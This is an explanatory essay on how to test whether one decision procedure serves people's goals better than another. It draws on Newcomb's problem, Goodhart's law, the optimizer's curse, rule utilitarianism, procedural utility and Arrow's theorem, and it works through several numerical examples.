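# Testing whether one decision procedure serves people's goals better than another

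## What it means to justify a decision procedure by its results

A decision procedure is a rule or method that an agent uses to make choices. For example, a shopper might always buy the tin with the lowest price per gram, or an investor might put the same sum into the same fund every month. Decision theory, a field between philosophy and economics, studies how agents ought to choose given what they want and believe. It includes several rival procedures that are more general than these, and philosophers have argued for decades over which is rational. One way to defend a procedure is by its results, claiming that people who use it get more of what they want than people who use a rival. Such claims are easier to make than to state in a form that anyone could check.

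Results are only one kind of reason for favouring a rule. Suppose two children take turns choosing the Friday film. Their parents may favour the arrangement because it has ended the quarrels, and they would drop it if the quarrels came back. This is an instrumental justification, which defends a procedure by how well its use achieves goals that one can state without mentioning the procedure. The parents may instead hold that taking turns is the fair way to choose, worth keeping even if it produced more sulking than a coin toss would. This is a terminal justification, which defends a procedure as worth following for its own sake. An instrumental justification needs a separately stated goal because, if the parents' goal were "that the children take turns", turn-taking would succeed by definition and no other arrangement could do as well.

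Political philosophers sort the arguments for democracy in much the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Democracy* separates instrumental arguments, which compare the outcomes of democracy with those of other methods, from arguments based on values in the method itself. Amartya Sen's observation that no independent country with a democratic government and a relatively free press has ever had a substantial famine is instrumental, and a single counterexample would refute it. Peter Singer argues instead that where people disagree about how to run their shared affairs, giving each person an equal say is a fair compromise between their rival claims to decide. His argument doesn't depend on whether democracies have fewer famines. Few writers on democracy ignore outcomes, and many accept both kinds of argument, but only the instrumental ones can be tested by results.

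### The standard and the method

A criterion of rightness is a standard that settles which choice is correct, whether or not anyone uses it to decide. People easily confuse it with a decision procedure, because the most obvious way to meet a standard is to think about it. Amanda Askell's forum post *Act utilitarianism* (2017) gives the example of a gun with a misaligned sight. The criterion of a good shot is that it hits the target, but the shooter has to aim two feet to the right to hit it. Similarly, the criterion of a good investment is its total return, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Consequentialism* points out, the best procedure for an investor may still be to buy an index fund.

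Philosophers developed this distinction mainly in arguments over act utilitarianism. In *Act utilitarianism*, Eggleston (2014) defines the theory as the view that an act is right if no other act available to the agent would have produced more overall well-being, and wrong otherwise. Overall well-being includes that of every being that can fare well or badly, anywhere and at any time. Plato's dialogues still please and bore students, so on this view the exact moral value of writing them is still changing. Nobody could calculate this total before acting, and critics have long concluded that the theory is useless.

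Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that such objections confuse an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions. The classic utilitarians had already said something similar. Bentham did not expect anyone to apply his calculus of pleasures and pains before every moral judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares utilitarianism with physics. The laws of motion govern the flight of a golf ball, but golfers do not calculate forces while planning a shot.

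If calculating well-being before each act would lower well-being, then act utilitarianism itself implies not just that people may skip the calculation but that they ought to. Askell gives several reasons to expect this. Calculating is far too slow for a decision like buying a can of soup. People who attempt it also tend to miss less obvious effects. A naive utilitarian who has promised to watch a purse might give it to a needy stranger, for example, without foreseeing that people would stop trusting him. And few people would like to learn that a friend was estimating how much good their conversation would do. Askell thinks that explicit calculation may still be worthwhile for large, impersonal decisions, such as how to allocate government funding or which career to follow, where there is time to be careful and enough is at stake to justify the effort.

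A theory can discourage its own use without contradiction, it seems, just as the shooter with the bad sight can aim to the right. Some opponents disagree and call such a theory self-refuting. Hooker raises a more serious worry in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*. He agrees that people who judge by consequences should decide mostly by rules, but finds it potentially problematic to prescribe rules for deciding and then leave them out of the standard of rightness. Rule utilitarians avoid this problem by including rules in the standard. They hold that an act is right if it is permitted by the rules whose general acceptance would do most for well-being.

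Comparing decision procedures doesn't require settling which moral standard is right. A standard defines what counts as doing well, and the comparison measures each procedure against it. Which everyday procedure does best by a given standard is then a factual question, though a hard one. A reader who replied to Askell's post suspected that utilitarians too quickly assume the answer would match common-sense morality.

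### Why one outcome proves little

Suppose two people agree on the standard and want to compare rules by their results. Verbeek's *Justifying Rational Choice* (2007), which asks whether success can justify a way of choosing, describes a choice between a certain $1 and a lottery ticket with a 10 per cent chance of paying $100. The agent cares only about money and is neutral towards risk, so each further dollar is worth the same to her. A rule that recommends the lottery will leave her with nothing nine times in ten, but many people would call that bad luck rather than reject the rule. Verbeek, borrowing from Robert Frank, uses the term "bad-outcomes-bad-decision-fallacy" for condemning the recommendation because the ticket lost. Praising it because the ticket won would be the same mistake.

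A sensible decision can turn out badly, as when a woman buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home and the bus crashes. Luck can also make an irrational decision succeed. In 1700 King Carl of Sweden attacked a far larger Russian army and won because a blizzard blinded the Russians. *Decision Theory FAQ* (crazy88, 2013) takes this example from a textbook by Peterson, who considers the attack the right decision in hindsight but an irrational one when the king made it.

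A handful of results could easily favor the worse rule, but enough repetition makes that unlikely. If one person takes the certain dollar and another takes a lottery ticket, the dollar-taker comes out ahead 90 per cent of the time. If ten people take the dollar and ten others take separate tickets, the dollar-takers still come out ahead about 35 per cent of the time, because that is the chance that all ten tickets lose. With fifty people in each group, this falls to about half of one per cent.

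The larger groups approximate expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The lottery gives 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $0 = $10, and the certain dollar gives $1. The $10 is an average that no ticket-holder actually receives. Expected utility is calculated the same way, but with utilities in place of dollars. A utility is a number that represents how much the agent values an outcome. Verbeek's agent values money in exact proportion to its amount, so both calculations rank her options the same way. On this view, a rule's merit depends on the success an agent could expect from it at the time of choice, not on luck.

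### The comparison statement

Expected utility ranks single acts. A procedure covers many choices, so a claim about procedures has to specify more. The full claim, which we can call the comparison statement, is that rule R beats rule S for these goals, these agents, these problems and this way of adopting the rule. The statement is neither true nor false until someone specifies every part.

The score that decides it has the same form as expected utility, with whole problems where outcomes stood before:

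Score(R) = w₁ · G(R, p₁) + w₂ · G(R, p₂) + … + wₙ · G(R, pₙ)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the decision situations that make up the problem class. Each w is the weight of a problem, for instance how often it comes up, and the weights add up to 1. G(R, p) is the expected goal achievement, in problem p, of agents of the chosen kind who have adopted rule R in the chosen way. Rule R beats rule S if R has the higher score.

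An invented case with two problems illustrates the formula. The first problem is Verbeek's choice. In the second, the agent chooses between a certain dollar and a 10 per cent chance of $5, which is worth 50 cents on average. The agent could follow one of three rules: always take the dollar, always take the lottery, or work out the averages and choose the option with the higher one. The third rule takes 20 cents' worth of the agent's time on each occasion.

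| Rule | First problem | Second problem | Score, problems equally common | Score, first problem 80% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the dollar | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Always take the lottery | $10.00 | $0.50 | $5.25 | $8.10 |
| Work out the averages | $9.80 | $0.80 | $5.30 | $8.00 |

The careful rule has a slight advantage when the two problems are equally common. When the first problem makes up more than 60 per cent of cases, the rule does worse than a crude habit because, as in the earlier example of the utilitarian's soup can, the calculation rarely changes the choice. It still costs 20 cents each time.

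Changing the goal or the agents can also reverse the ranking. If an agent's only goal is to get the one dollar she needs for the bus home tonight, taking the dollar succeeds every time, while taking the lottery succeeds one time in ten. If the agents are slow at arithmetic, the third rule costs them more than 20 cents and may never be worth using.

People most often fail to specify how a procedure is adopted. Verbeek illustrates why this matters with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A millionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who can form the plan today to drink a toxin tomorrow that causes a day or two of sickness. By tomorrow there will be no reason left to drink it. People who reconsider their plans at every step foresee this and cannot form the plan, while people known to stick to their plans are believable and collect the money. Their rule benefits them partly because they have it,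 apart from the merits of any act it recommends. Verbeek therefore separates the effects of applying a procedure from the effects of accepting it. The old complaint that people who accept utilitarianism end up less happy overall is about the effects of accepting it.

The Rae–Taylor theorem, from voting theory, is an example of justifying a decision procedure by its results. According to the theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, majority rule maximizes each person's expected utility if each person is equally likely to prefer either of two alternatives. The goal is getting one's way, the agents are voters who cannot foresee which side they will be on, and the problems are choices between two options. Suppose there are three voters whose preferences are independent. Under majority rule, a given voter gets her way 75 per cent of the time, since she loses only when both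 of the others oppose her. She gets her way about 67 per cent of the time if one voter drawn by lot decides for everyone, and 62.5 per cent if any change needs unanimous consent. The theorem does not cover a voter who expects to be in the minority year after year, or who has a special attachment to the way things are.

To test a rule, a researcher first has to set the goal and a measure of it, decide whether the test varies single choices, rules or the adoption of rules, and choose the problems and their weights. Proofs, simulations or data from real people can supply the values of G only after these choices are made.

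### Newcomb's problem

The expected achievement in that formula depends on probabilities, and decision theorists disagree about which probabilities an agent should use. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* introduces the issue with a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that, whether she passes or fails, she would have had more fun by not studying. Her mistake is to treat passing as equally likely either way, when the probabilities must depend on the act. The textbook gives her a 90 per cent chance of passing if she studies and 20 per cent if she does not. With its utilities for the four outcomes, studying has an expected utility of 0.1, compared with −0.6 for not studying.

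Results can depend on an act in two ways. Studying causes passing, and it is also evidence of passing. A student deciding whether to study will reach the same decision whichever of these she considers. The physicist William Newcomb devised a problem in which the two lead to different decisions, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*.

An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is opaque, and the agent may take either the opaque box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. If the forecast was that the agent would take only the opaque box, the predictor put $1,000,000 in it; if the forecast was that the agent would take both, the predictor left it empty. The agent knows all this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Decision Theory* sets out the payoffs:

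| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act it expects to cause the best results. The choice cannot change what is already in the box. If q is the probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is, so the agent takes both.

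Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected results, treating the act itself as evidence about what those results will be. Taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that it is full. For a predictor who is right 95 per cent of the time, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* puts the value of taking one box at 950,000 and of taking both at 51,000, so an agent who follows EDT takes one. At these stakes, EDT favours taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent.

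After more than fifty years of debate, philosophers still disagree about who is right. Even if we judge the agents by their results, the verdict depends on whether a test varies the single choice or the rule behind it. The case is useful for comparing procedures because both agents want the same thing, money, and both maximize expected utility as they understand it.

### Two claims about success

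If a comparison statement is true, one rule serves certain goals better than another. Many writers want to conclude further that the better-performing rule is the rational one. Verbeek divides this further step into two claims. The first is that success is necessary, so a procedure that fails to produce successful choices cannot be the correct one. The second is that success is also sufficient, so if a choice is successful, the procedure that recommends it is rational for that reason. He calls the combined doctrine pragmatic foundationalism, a name he takes from Edward McClennen.

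On Verbeek's reading, McClennen and David Gauthier both held this view. They attacked the standard theories of choice by describing situations in which people who follow those theories do worse than they could, which relies on the first claim. They then recommended their own alternatives because people who follow them do better, which relies on the second. One can accept the first claim without the second. The money pump, a stock argument against circular preferences, relies only on the first. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay for each of a series of trades that leaves her with what she started with and less money, which is worse by her own standards.

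Both claims seem right when an agent makes a single choice and chance plays no part, since a procedure that passes over the best available outcome has surely gone wrong. The $100 lottery shows that neither claim can be about actual success when chance is involved, and a defender will naturally substitute expected success. Newcomb's problem complicates that repair, because followers of CDT and of EDT calculate the expectation differently and each can say they have maximized it.

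Verbeek himself rejects the doctrine, even for choices that involve no chance. He considers success one consideration among several and thinks that justifying a procedure requires, at most, a justified belief that it will succeed. David Velleman, whose argument Verbeek discusses, objects that choosing a procedure for its success presupposes a procedure for choosing. Some defenders of CDT also dispute the second claim. They grant that people who take one box end up richer but deny that this makes the choice rational. Nobody in these disputes has to reject a comparison statement, because a person can agree that users of one rule get more of what they want and still deny that the rule is rational.

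## Fixing the goals and the measure of success

A comparison statement names a goal, and testing it requires a numerical measure of how well each rule achieves that goal. A researcher should choose both the goal and the measure before seeing any results. Suppose two rules are equally good and someone compares them on five unrelated measures. Either rule is equally likely to come out ahead on each measure, so an advocate of the first rule has a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one on which it wins. If the advocate can pick the measure afterwards, the win is very weak evidence that the rule is better. For this reason, medical researchers register a trial's main outcome before the trial starts.

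Suppose a town library is comparing rules for buying books. "Getting people reading" is too vague a goal for any rule to fail at. "The hours that residents spend reading library books over the next year" is better because it specifies the people and the period without mentioning any buying rule. The library cannot observe those hours, but it could use its loan records as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. Money is the usual proxy in decision theory. The agent in Verbeek's lottery example cares only about money, so for her the proxy and the goal are the same, but for nearly everyone else they can differ.

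### Goodhart's law

To control inflation, central banks began in the early 1970s to set targets for the amount of money in the economy. Of the several ways to measure that amount, each country tended to choose the one that had had the most stable relationship with incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. The economist Charles Goodhart recounts in *Goodhart’s law* (2018) how this led him to remark, at a conference in Sydney, that a stable pattern in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a throwaway line, based on limited observations. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997),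 an article on the auditing of British universities.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways a measure can fail, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They had regulators, public policy and machine learning in mind, but their definitions apply just as well to someone who tries several rules and adopts the one with the best score.

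Suppose the library tries a different buying rule at each branch for a month and adopts the rule with the most loans. The winning branch probably had both a good rule and some luck, such as a school project that brought in extra borrowers. Selecting for a high score selects for both, an effect called regressional Goodhart. In the simplest model, the measure is the goal plus random noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height correlates with ability, but the tallest candidate is rarely the best player. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

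Extremal Goodhart occurs when the winning score lies outside the range in which anyone has checked the measure. Among a library's ordinary rules for buying books, more loans may well mean more reading. But a rule of buying only very thin books could raise loans to record levels while total hours of reading fell, because borrowers would finish each book quickly and come back for another. Sometimes this happens because the original relationship was only a rough approximation that held within the observed range, and sometimes because the relationship changes at a boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. In both cases, the most extreme score is the one that most needs checking against the goal.

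In causal Goodhart, the person using the measure interferes with whatever connected it to the goal. If the library cuts the loan period from four weeks to two and counts each renewal as a loan, its figures will rise even if nobody reads more. Loans indicated reading only while the borrowing rules stayed the same. This kind of interference can happen even when the person understands the situation correctly. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a planner who uses a good model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills, then builds so many in one place that they slow the wind.

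Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own aims. If branch managers favour different buying rules and know how the library will choose between them, they can ask their friends to borrow many books. Whoever does the measuring may also create the problem by offering a reward. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, British authorities paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

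*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, objects that the classification's "adversarial" category is too broad to be of much use and that regressional Goodhart does not seem to be what the original law was about. Manheim and Garrabrant themselves say that their categories do not match what Goodhart first discussed. The distinctions are still useful for testing rules, because the different kinds of failure need different remedies. A longer trial at more branches would average out the school project, but it would do nothing about the thin books, the shorter loan period or the managers' friends.

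The harm a proxy does also depends on how large its errors can get. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the result depends on how often very large gaps occur between the measure and the goal (the tail of the gap's distribution). If enormous errors are fairly common, an enormous score is more likely to come from an error than from a good rule.

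### The optimizer's curse

Even a measure with no systematic error will, on average, overstate how well the winner of a comparison performed. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed this for decision analysis, in which an analyst estimates the value of each option and recommends the one with the highest estimate.

Suppose a researcher tests ten rules. Their true values vary independently according to a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. Each test adds an independent measurement error, also normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The variances add, so the scores have variance 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The top score therefore averages

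1.54 × 1.41 ≈ 2.18.

Differences in value and in error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half of any score is real value. The winning rule scored 2.18 but is worth about 1.09. A researcher who reports its score as its value overstates it by a factor of two, even though the measurements are unbiased and the researcher is honest.

The researcher was still right to choose that rule. A rule picked at random would be worth 0 on average. The truly best of the ten would be worth 1.54, but nobody can identify it from these scores. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, argues more generally that the curse is in the over-optimistic estimate, not in the decision.

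The result does not depend on the bell curve. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The top-scoring rule has at least as high a score as the truly best rule, and its true value is no higher. Its error, meaning its score minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the truly best rule's error. Which rule is truly best does not depend on the measurements, so that rule's error averages zero. The top-scoring rule's error must therefore average zero or more.

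Smith and Winkler calculated the expected overestimate for several sets of fixed true values. If the options are all equally good, it is 0.85 of a standard deviation with three options and 1.54 with ten. It shrinks when the options really differ, because the top scorer is then more often the best option. With three options one standard deviation apart, the top scorer is the best 73 per cent of the time. The paper originally gave an expected overestimate of 0.22 for that case, but Smith and Winkler (2007) found an error in their simulation and corrected the figure to 0.54. The overestimate therefore shrinks more slowly than the original paper suggested. Errors that all the options share also reduce the overestimate. If the library tries its rules in the same month, for example, a cold spell that keeps everyone indoors raises all the scores by a similar amount.

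Smith and Winkler propose combining each score with a prior, an estimate made before any testing of how the true values are spread. In the example above, this halves every score and leaves the order unchanged, because all the scores are equally noisy. If some tests are noisier than others, the correction can change the winner. Suppose one rule scores 2.0 in a small trial with an error variance of 3, and another scores 1.2 in a large trial with an error variance of 0.25. The share of each score to keep is the variance of the true values divided by the total variance, which is 1/(1 + 3), or a quarter, for the first rule and 1/(1 + 0.25), or four fifths, for the second. The corrected values are 0.5 and 0.96, so the second rule is the better choice despite its lower score.

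Ben-Haim asks where the prior should come from. If nobody has tested rules of this kind before, the researcher has to guess how much they differ, and the size of the correction depends on that guess. The researcher can avoid guessing by testing the winner again on fresh cases. The luck that helped it win does not carry over, so its second score will average 1.09. The second score is an unbiased estimate of that rule's value, but not of the value of the best of the ten. Van Hasselt (2013) points out in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* that no estimator of the best rule's value is unbiased in general.

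### When a rule becomes an end

People can come to pursue a rule instead of the goal it serves, just as they can with a measure. John Stuart Mill described in *Utilitarianism* how people first want money for what it will buy and then come to want it for itself. The sociologist Robert Merton, in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), described a similar change in how people treat rules. An organization adopts a rule because it usually helps get the work done, and trains its staff to follow it strictly. In time they come to care about following the rule even where it defeats its purpose. One of Merton's examples is Bernt Balchen, the pilot who flew the explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Officials refused Balchen American citizenship because his time in the Antarctic, on an American expedition, had interrupted his five years of continuous residence.

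One way to find out whether a rule is still a means to a goal is to ask its followers what would make them give it up. If the parents in the film example would keep turn-taking even after the quarrels came back, preventing quarrels is no longer their reason for it. A satisfaction survey of a rule's long-standing followers will also measure their attachment to the rule along with its results, so it will favour whichever rule has been in use longer.

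In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956), the philosopher J. J. C. Smart argued against rule utilitarians and objected to following rules when the reasons for them no longer apply. Suppose that following some rule gives the best results in 99 per cent of cases. Smart agrees that people who are short of time, or who might not be impartial, should follow it. But suppose someone has worked out the consequences, trusts her calculation and knows that breaking the rule this time would prevent some misery. Smart thinks that if she obeys anyway, she is treating the rule as an idol, an attitude he called rule worship.

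The usual reply is that looking for exceptions has disadvantages. Suppose that one case in a hundred is a real exception, in which breaking the rule gains 50 units of whatever the goal is, and that checking a case uses up 1 unit. Over a hundred cases, a person who always checks uses up 100 units to gain 50. She will also make mistakes. If she wrongly sees an exception in two of the other 99 cases and loses 50 units each time, she ends up 150 units behind someone who never checks.

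This shows that it can be sensible not to look for exceptions. It does not help the person in Smart's example, who has already looked and so would save no effort by obeying the rule. To defend her obedience by its results, one would have to find some further harm in breaking the rule, such as other people losing trust in her, and Smart can answer that she should have included that harm in her calculation. In practice, people often avoid the dilemma by writing the obvious exceptions into the rule. "Keep off the grass unless someone is lying hurt on it" takes no extra effort to apply, and it works better than both blind obedience and constant checking.

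### Counting the value of a procedure

Some people value a procedure for itself while still keeping its purpose in mind. They would rather lose a fair vote than have someone impose the same result on them. Economists call this procedural utility. Bruno Frey, Matthias Benz and Alois Stutzer argue in *Introducing Procedural Utility* (2004) that people care about how a result comes about as well as what it is, partly because a good procedure makes them feel respected and in control of their lives.

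Frey and Stutzer looked for evidence that people value taking part in decisions as well as the outcomes. They studied Switzerland, where citizens have stronger rights to vote directly on laws in some cantons than in others. Citizens of cantons with stronger voting rights reported greater satisfaction with life. The difference between cantons was smaller for foreign residents, who live under the same laws but cannot vote on them. Frey and Stutzer attributed this gap between citizens and foreigners to the value of being able to take part. The gap is only suggestive, because citizens and foreigners differ in other ways. But the design is sensible because it compares people who get roughly the same outcomes from a procedure and differ in whether they can take part in it.

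A comparison of rules should not ignore this value, since for many people it is part of what they want. But if it goes into the score unannounced, an advocate can rescue any rule by claiming that people love following it. The solution is to measure the two kinds of value separately and state the exchange rate between them:

Total(R) = O(R) + k · P(R)

Here O(R) is the value of the outcomes under rule R, P(R) is the value people place on how the decision is made, and k is how many units of outcome value one unit of procedural value is worth. As an example with invented figures, suppose colleagues who have lunch together every week can either let one well-informed person choose the restaurant or vote on it.

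| Rule | Enjoyment of the meal | Value of having a say | Total, k = 0 | Total, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person chooses | 7 | 1 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Everyone votes | 6 | 4 | 6.0 | 8.0 |

The well-informed colleague finds better meals, and voting scores higher only if k is greater than one third. This table shows readers what the group gives up by voting, which a single total of 8.0 would not, so they can decide whether it is worth it.

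The two columns must not count the same thing twice. A colleague who is pleased with the vote may rate the soup more highly, so it would be better to collect food ratings from people who do not know how the group chose the restaurant. The procedural value should also be something that any of the rival rules could provide to some degree. "Having a say" qualifies, because people have a little of it even when one person chooses, if that person listens. "Following the voting rule" does not, because any rule would succeed if success meant following it.

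### When no outcome is best

Some goals do not produce a stable ranking of outcomes. Verbeek gives the example of an agent who wants to avoid regret. She can choose one of three lotteries, whose prizes depend on which of three events occurs, and she has no idea how likely the events are. Her regret is the difference between what she receives and the most she could have received under the same event. She chooses the lottery whose largest possible regret is smallest.

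| Lottery | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Largest regret, choosing from A, B and C | Largest regret, choosing from A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | $2 | $10 | 8 | 8 |
| B | $10 | $5 | $1 | 9 | – |
| C | $0 | $10 | $4 | 10 | 6 |

With all three lotteries on offer, A could leave her at most $8 short of the best prize, under the second event. B and C could each leave her further short, so she chooses A. If B is not available, she chooses C, even though A and C have not changed. The best prize under the first event is now the $5 from A instead of the $10 from B, so winning nothing with C under that event leaves her $5 short instead of $10.

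Her preferences form a circle, since she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. (Verbeek writes that B wins every pairwise comparison, but on the figures in his table it loses to A.) Such preferences are open to the money pump, and they also make it impossible to say which of several rules has served her best. Suppose she must either take B now or give it up and choose between A and C later. If she plans to take A and sticks to her plan, she gets A. If she plans to take A but reconsiders once B has gone, she gets C. If she foresees that she will reconsider, she compares B with C and takes B now. Whichever way she plans, one of the other two would have given her an outcome she prefers.

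Verbeek recommends sticking to the plan and taking A. He argues that a person who cares about regret should still take account of options she has given up, so B should count even after it is gone. That may be right, but it is an argument about what her standard should include, and measuring her results could not replace it. The problem comes from her goal rather than the lotteries. If she wanted as much money as possible on average and considered the three events equally likely, A would be worth $5.67, B $5.33 and C $4.67, so A would be best whatever else was on offer. With a goal like minimizing regret, a researcher has to specify the available options along with the goal, because removing an option that nobody would have chosen can change which option is best.

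### Whose goals

A group's goals may not give a clear ranking of methods even if each member's goals do, which is a problem for the common claim that one method serves "our goals" better than another. Suppose the library has three possible buying rules: buy what readers request, buy prize-winners, or buy reference books. Ann ranks them in that order. Ben ranks prize-winners first, then reference books, then requests. Cal ranks reference books first, then requests, then prize-winners. Two of the three prefer requests to prize-winners, two prefer prize-winners to reference books, and two prefer reference books to requests. The majority's preferences form a cycle, as the regret-avoider's did.

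Many philosophers believed that a better scientific theory is, generally speaking, one that makes its users more likely to achieve their goals. Darmstadter (1975), in *Better Theories*, raised a problem for this view when users' goals differ. He imagines two travellers in an unfamiliar country who have different tastes in motels. Each looks for a good motel every evening and, starting with out-of-date maps and guidebooks, gradually develops a theory of where the roads and motels are. Each traveller's theory works fairly well for him, but neither would often find an acceptable motel by using the other's. There may be no answer to which theory is better at achieving "our" goals, because the phrase assumes that we can combine different people's preferences into one ranking.

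He supports this with a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved that no method for turning individual rankings into a group ranking satisfies all four of the following conditions. First, the method works for any combination of individual rankings. Second, if everyone prefers x to y, the group does too. Third, the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank those two, so adding strawberry to the menu cannot make the group switch from vanilla to chocolate. Fourth, no one person's preferences always determine the group's ranking.

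Darmstadter argues that even a true theory might not suit everyone, because it might be too cumbersome to use. A well-staffed atlas publisher could apply a true theory of map-making, but the travellers lack the staff and equipment, and a simple false theory may help them find a bed sooner. He also does not think that accuracy can replace goals as a neutral measure, because no manageable theory is accurate about everything, and people with different concerns will want it to be accurate about different things.

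The argument about theories also applies to decision procedures, within limits. Arrow's theorem applies only when there are at least three alternatives, so a majority vote can rank two rules without breaking any of the conditions. The theorem also assumes that we know only the order of each person's preferences. If the library could measure how many hours of reading each rule would bring each resident, it could add up the hours and avoid the circle. But adding them treats an hour of Ann's reading as worth the same as an hour of Ben's, which is a value judgment that cannot be derived from the measurements.

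Darmstadter writes that he still prefers democracy to dictatorship, although Arrow's theorem prevents him from justifying this by appeal to a general will. He doesn't conclude that all such preferences are arbitrary. A comparison statement can likewise specify whose goals it covers instead of appealing to "our goals". If one buying rule gives every resident at least as many hours of reading as another, and gives some residents more, it is better on any weighting that counts everyone. If it gives Ann more and Ben fewer, whoever claims that it is better has to say how much each of them counts. A critic who weighs them differently can accept all the measurements and still prefer the other rule.

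## Choosing what to vary: single choices, rules or the adoption of rules

Once the library has chosen hours of reading as its goal, it has to decide what to vary. It could compare single purchases, such as a new thriller and a new cookery book. It could compare buying rules by adding up the effects of all the purchases each rule leads to. Or it could compare what happens when a branch adopts a rule and its readers know about it. If a branch announces that it will buy whatever readers request, people may come in to make requests and borrow a book while they are there. That extra reading comes from the announcement, and some of it happens before the branch has bought anything.

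For a library, the three comparisons will usually give the same result, but in decision theory they can give opposite results. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene, 2018) traces the disagreement over Newcomb's problem to this conflict.

### Greene's experimental approach

Greene wants decision theorists to work like researchers testing a medicine, who give it to some patients and not to others, keep everything else the same and record who recovers. Decision theorists would vary either acts or decision theories, hold fixed whatever the variation does not affect, and record how much the agents get of what they value. He calls a theory "success-first" if the case for it is that agents who use it do well, whatever one thinks of its axioms. These are thought experiments, because the description of a decision problem is enough to work out the results.

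Comparing decision procedures by their results is harder because most decision theorists believe that what an agent ought to do depends on her beliefs, and beliefs alone do not determine results. In Nozick's original wording of Newcomb's problem, the agent has "enormous confidence" in the predictor. She could be wrong, so we can't infer from her confidence how much money she will take home.

Greene deals with this in three steps. He first describes the agent's beliefs in as much detail as the problem needs, including her probabilities and her views about what causes what. He then constructs an idealized case in which those beliefs are accurate, so that something she considers 95 per cent likely happens in 95 per cent of repetitions. Finally, he averages the results in that case for different acts, or for agents with different theories. He thinks philosophers have been doing this all along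 without saying so. The common remark that people who take one box end up richer makes sense only if the predictor is as good as the agent believes. Some problems may be too vague for the second step, but Greene sees no reason why they should count against the results for problems that are clear enough.

He applies the method to the philosopher James Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem. On Monday a rich psychologist offers you a thousand-dollar bill. The previous Friday, the psychologist predicted whether you would take it, and he paid $1,000,000 into your bank account if he predicted that you would refuse. Accepting the bill corresponds to taking both boxes in the standard version.

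Suppose the experiment varies acts. By Monday you can't change whether the deposit was made, so the experimenter has to hold that fixed. Accepting then causes a gain of $1,000 either way, just as taking both boxes does.

If the experiment varies decision theories, it has to start earlier, when the agents adopt their theories. The psychologist's prediction is then one of the effects of adopting a theory, so holding it fixed would hide part of what the experimenter wants to measure. If the psychologist is right 95 per cent of the time, agents whose theory recommends refusing average $950,000, and those whose theory recommends accepting average $51,000.

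These are the same figures that EDT produces, but they do not depend on treating an act as evidence. A follower of EDT could run a different experiment, which leaves the prediction uncontrolled and records how much money those who refuse and those who accept have on average. That would establish a correlation, whereas Greene's experiment on theories measures what adopting a theory causes, so a person who cares only about causes can still favour one-boxing. Greene thinks that the two sides disagree about what to vary, and that the long debate over how to define expected utility has been a distraction.

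Greene's reason for varying theories is that it would be odd if being rational stopped people from getting what they want, as false beliefs, weak abilities and bad luck can. If two agents have the same goals, beliefs, abilities and luck, he expects the more rational one to do better on average.

The choice of what to vary also determines which drawbacks of a procedure a test can detect. An act has the same results however the agent arrived at it, so an experiment on acts cannot measure the time she spent deciding. The earlier example of the dollar and the lottery ticket compared rules, so it counted the 20 cents that the careful rule lost each time. For agents with limited time or ability, Greene recommends varying the theory and taking a weighted average of its results over a set of problems. The score in a comparison statement works the same way.

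### The transparent boxes and the smoking lesion

Allan Gibbard and William Harper described a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent sees what is in both boxes before she chooses. CDT still recommends taking both, since doing so gets her $1,000 more whatever she sees. EDT does too, because once she has looked, her choice gives her no further evidence about the contents.

Followers of both theories therefore tend to find the big box empty and leave with $1,000. An agent who takes only the big box whatever she sees will usually find a million in it. If the predictor is right 95 per cent of the time, agents who follow this one-box rule again average $950,000, and followers of the two theories average $51,000. But one in twenty followers of the one-box rule will find the big box empty and leave with nothing, although they can see $1,000 in the other box. Greene reports that the philosopher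 Frank Arntzenius calls people who favour one-boxing here "insane".

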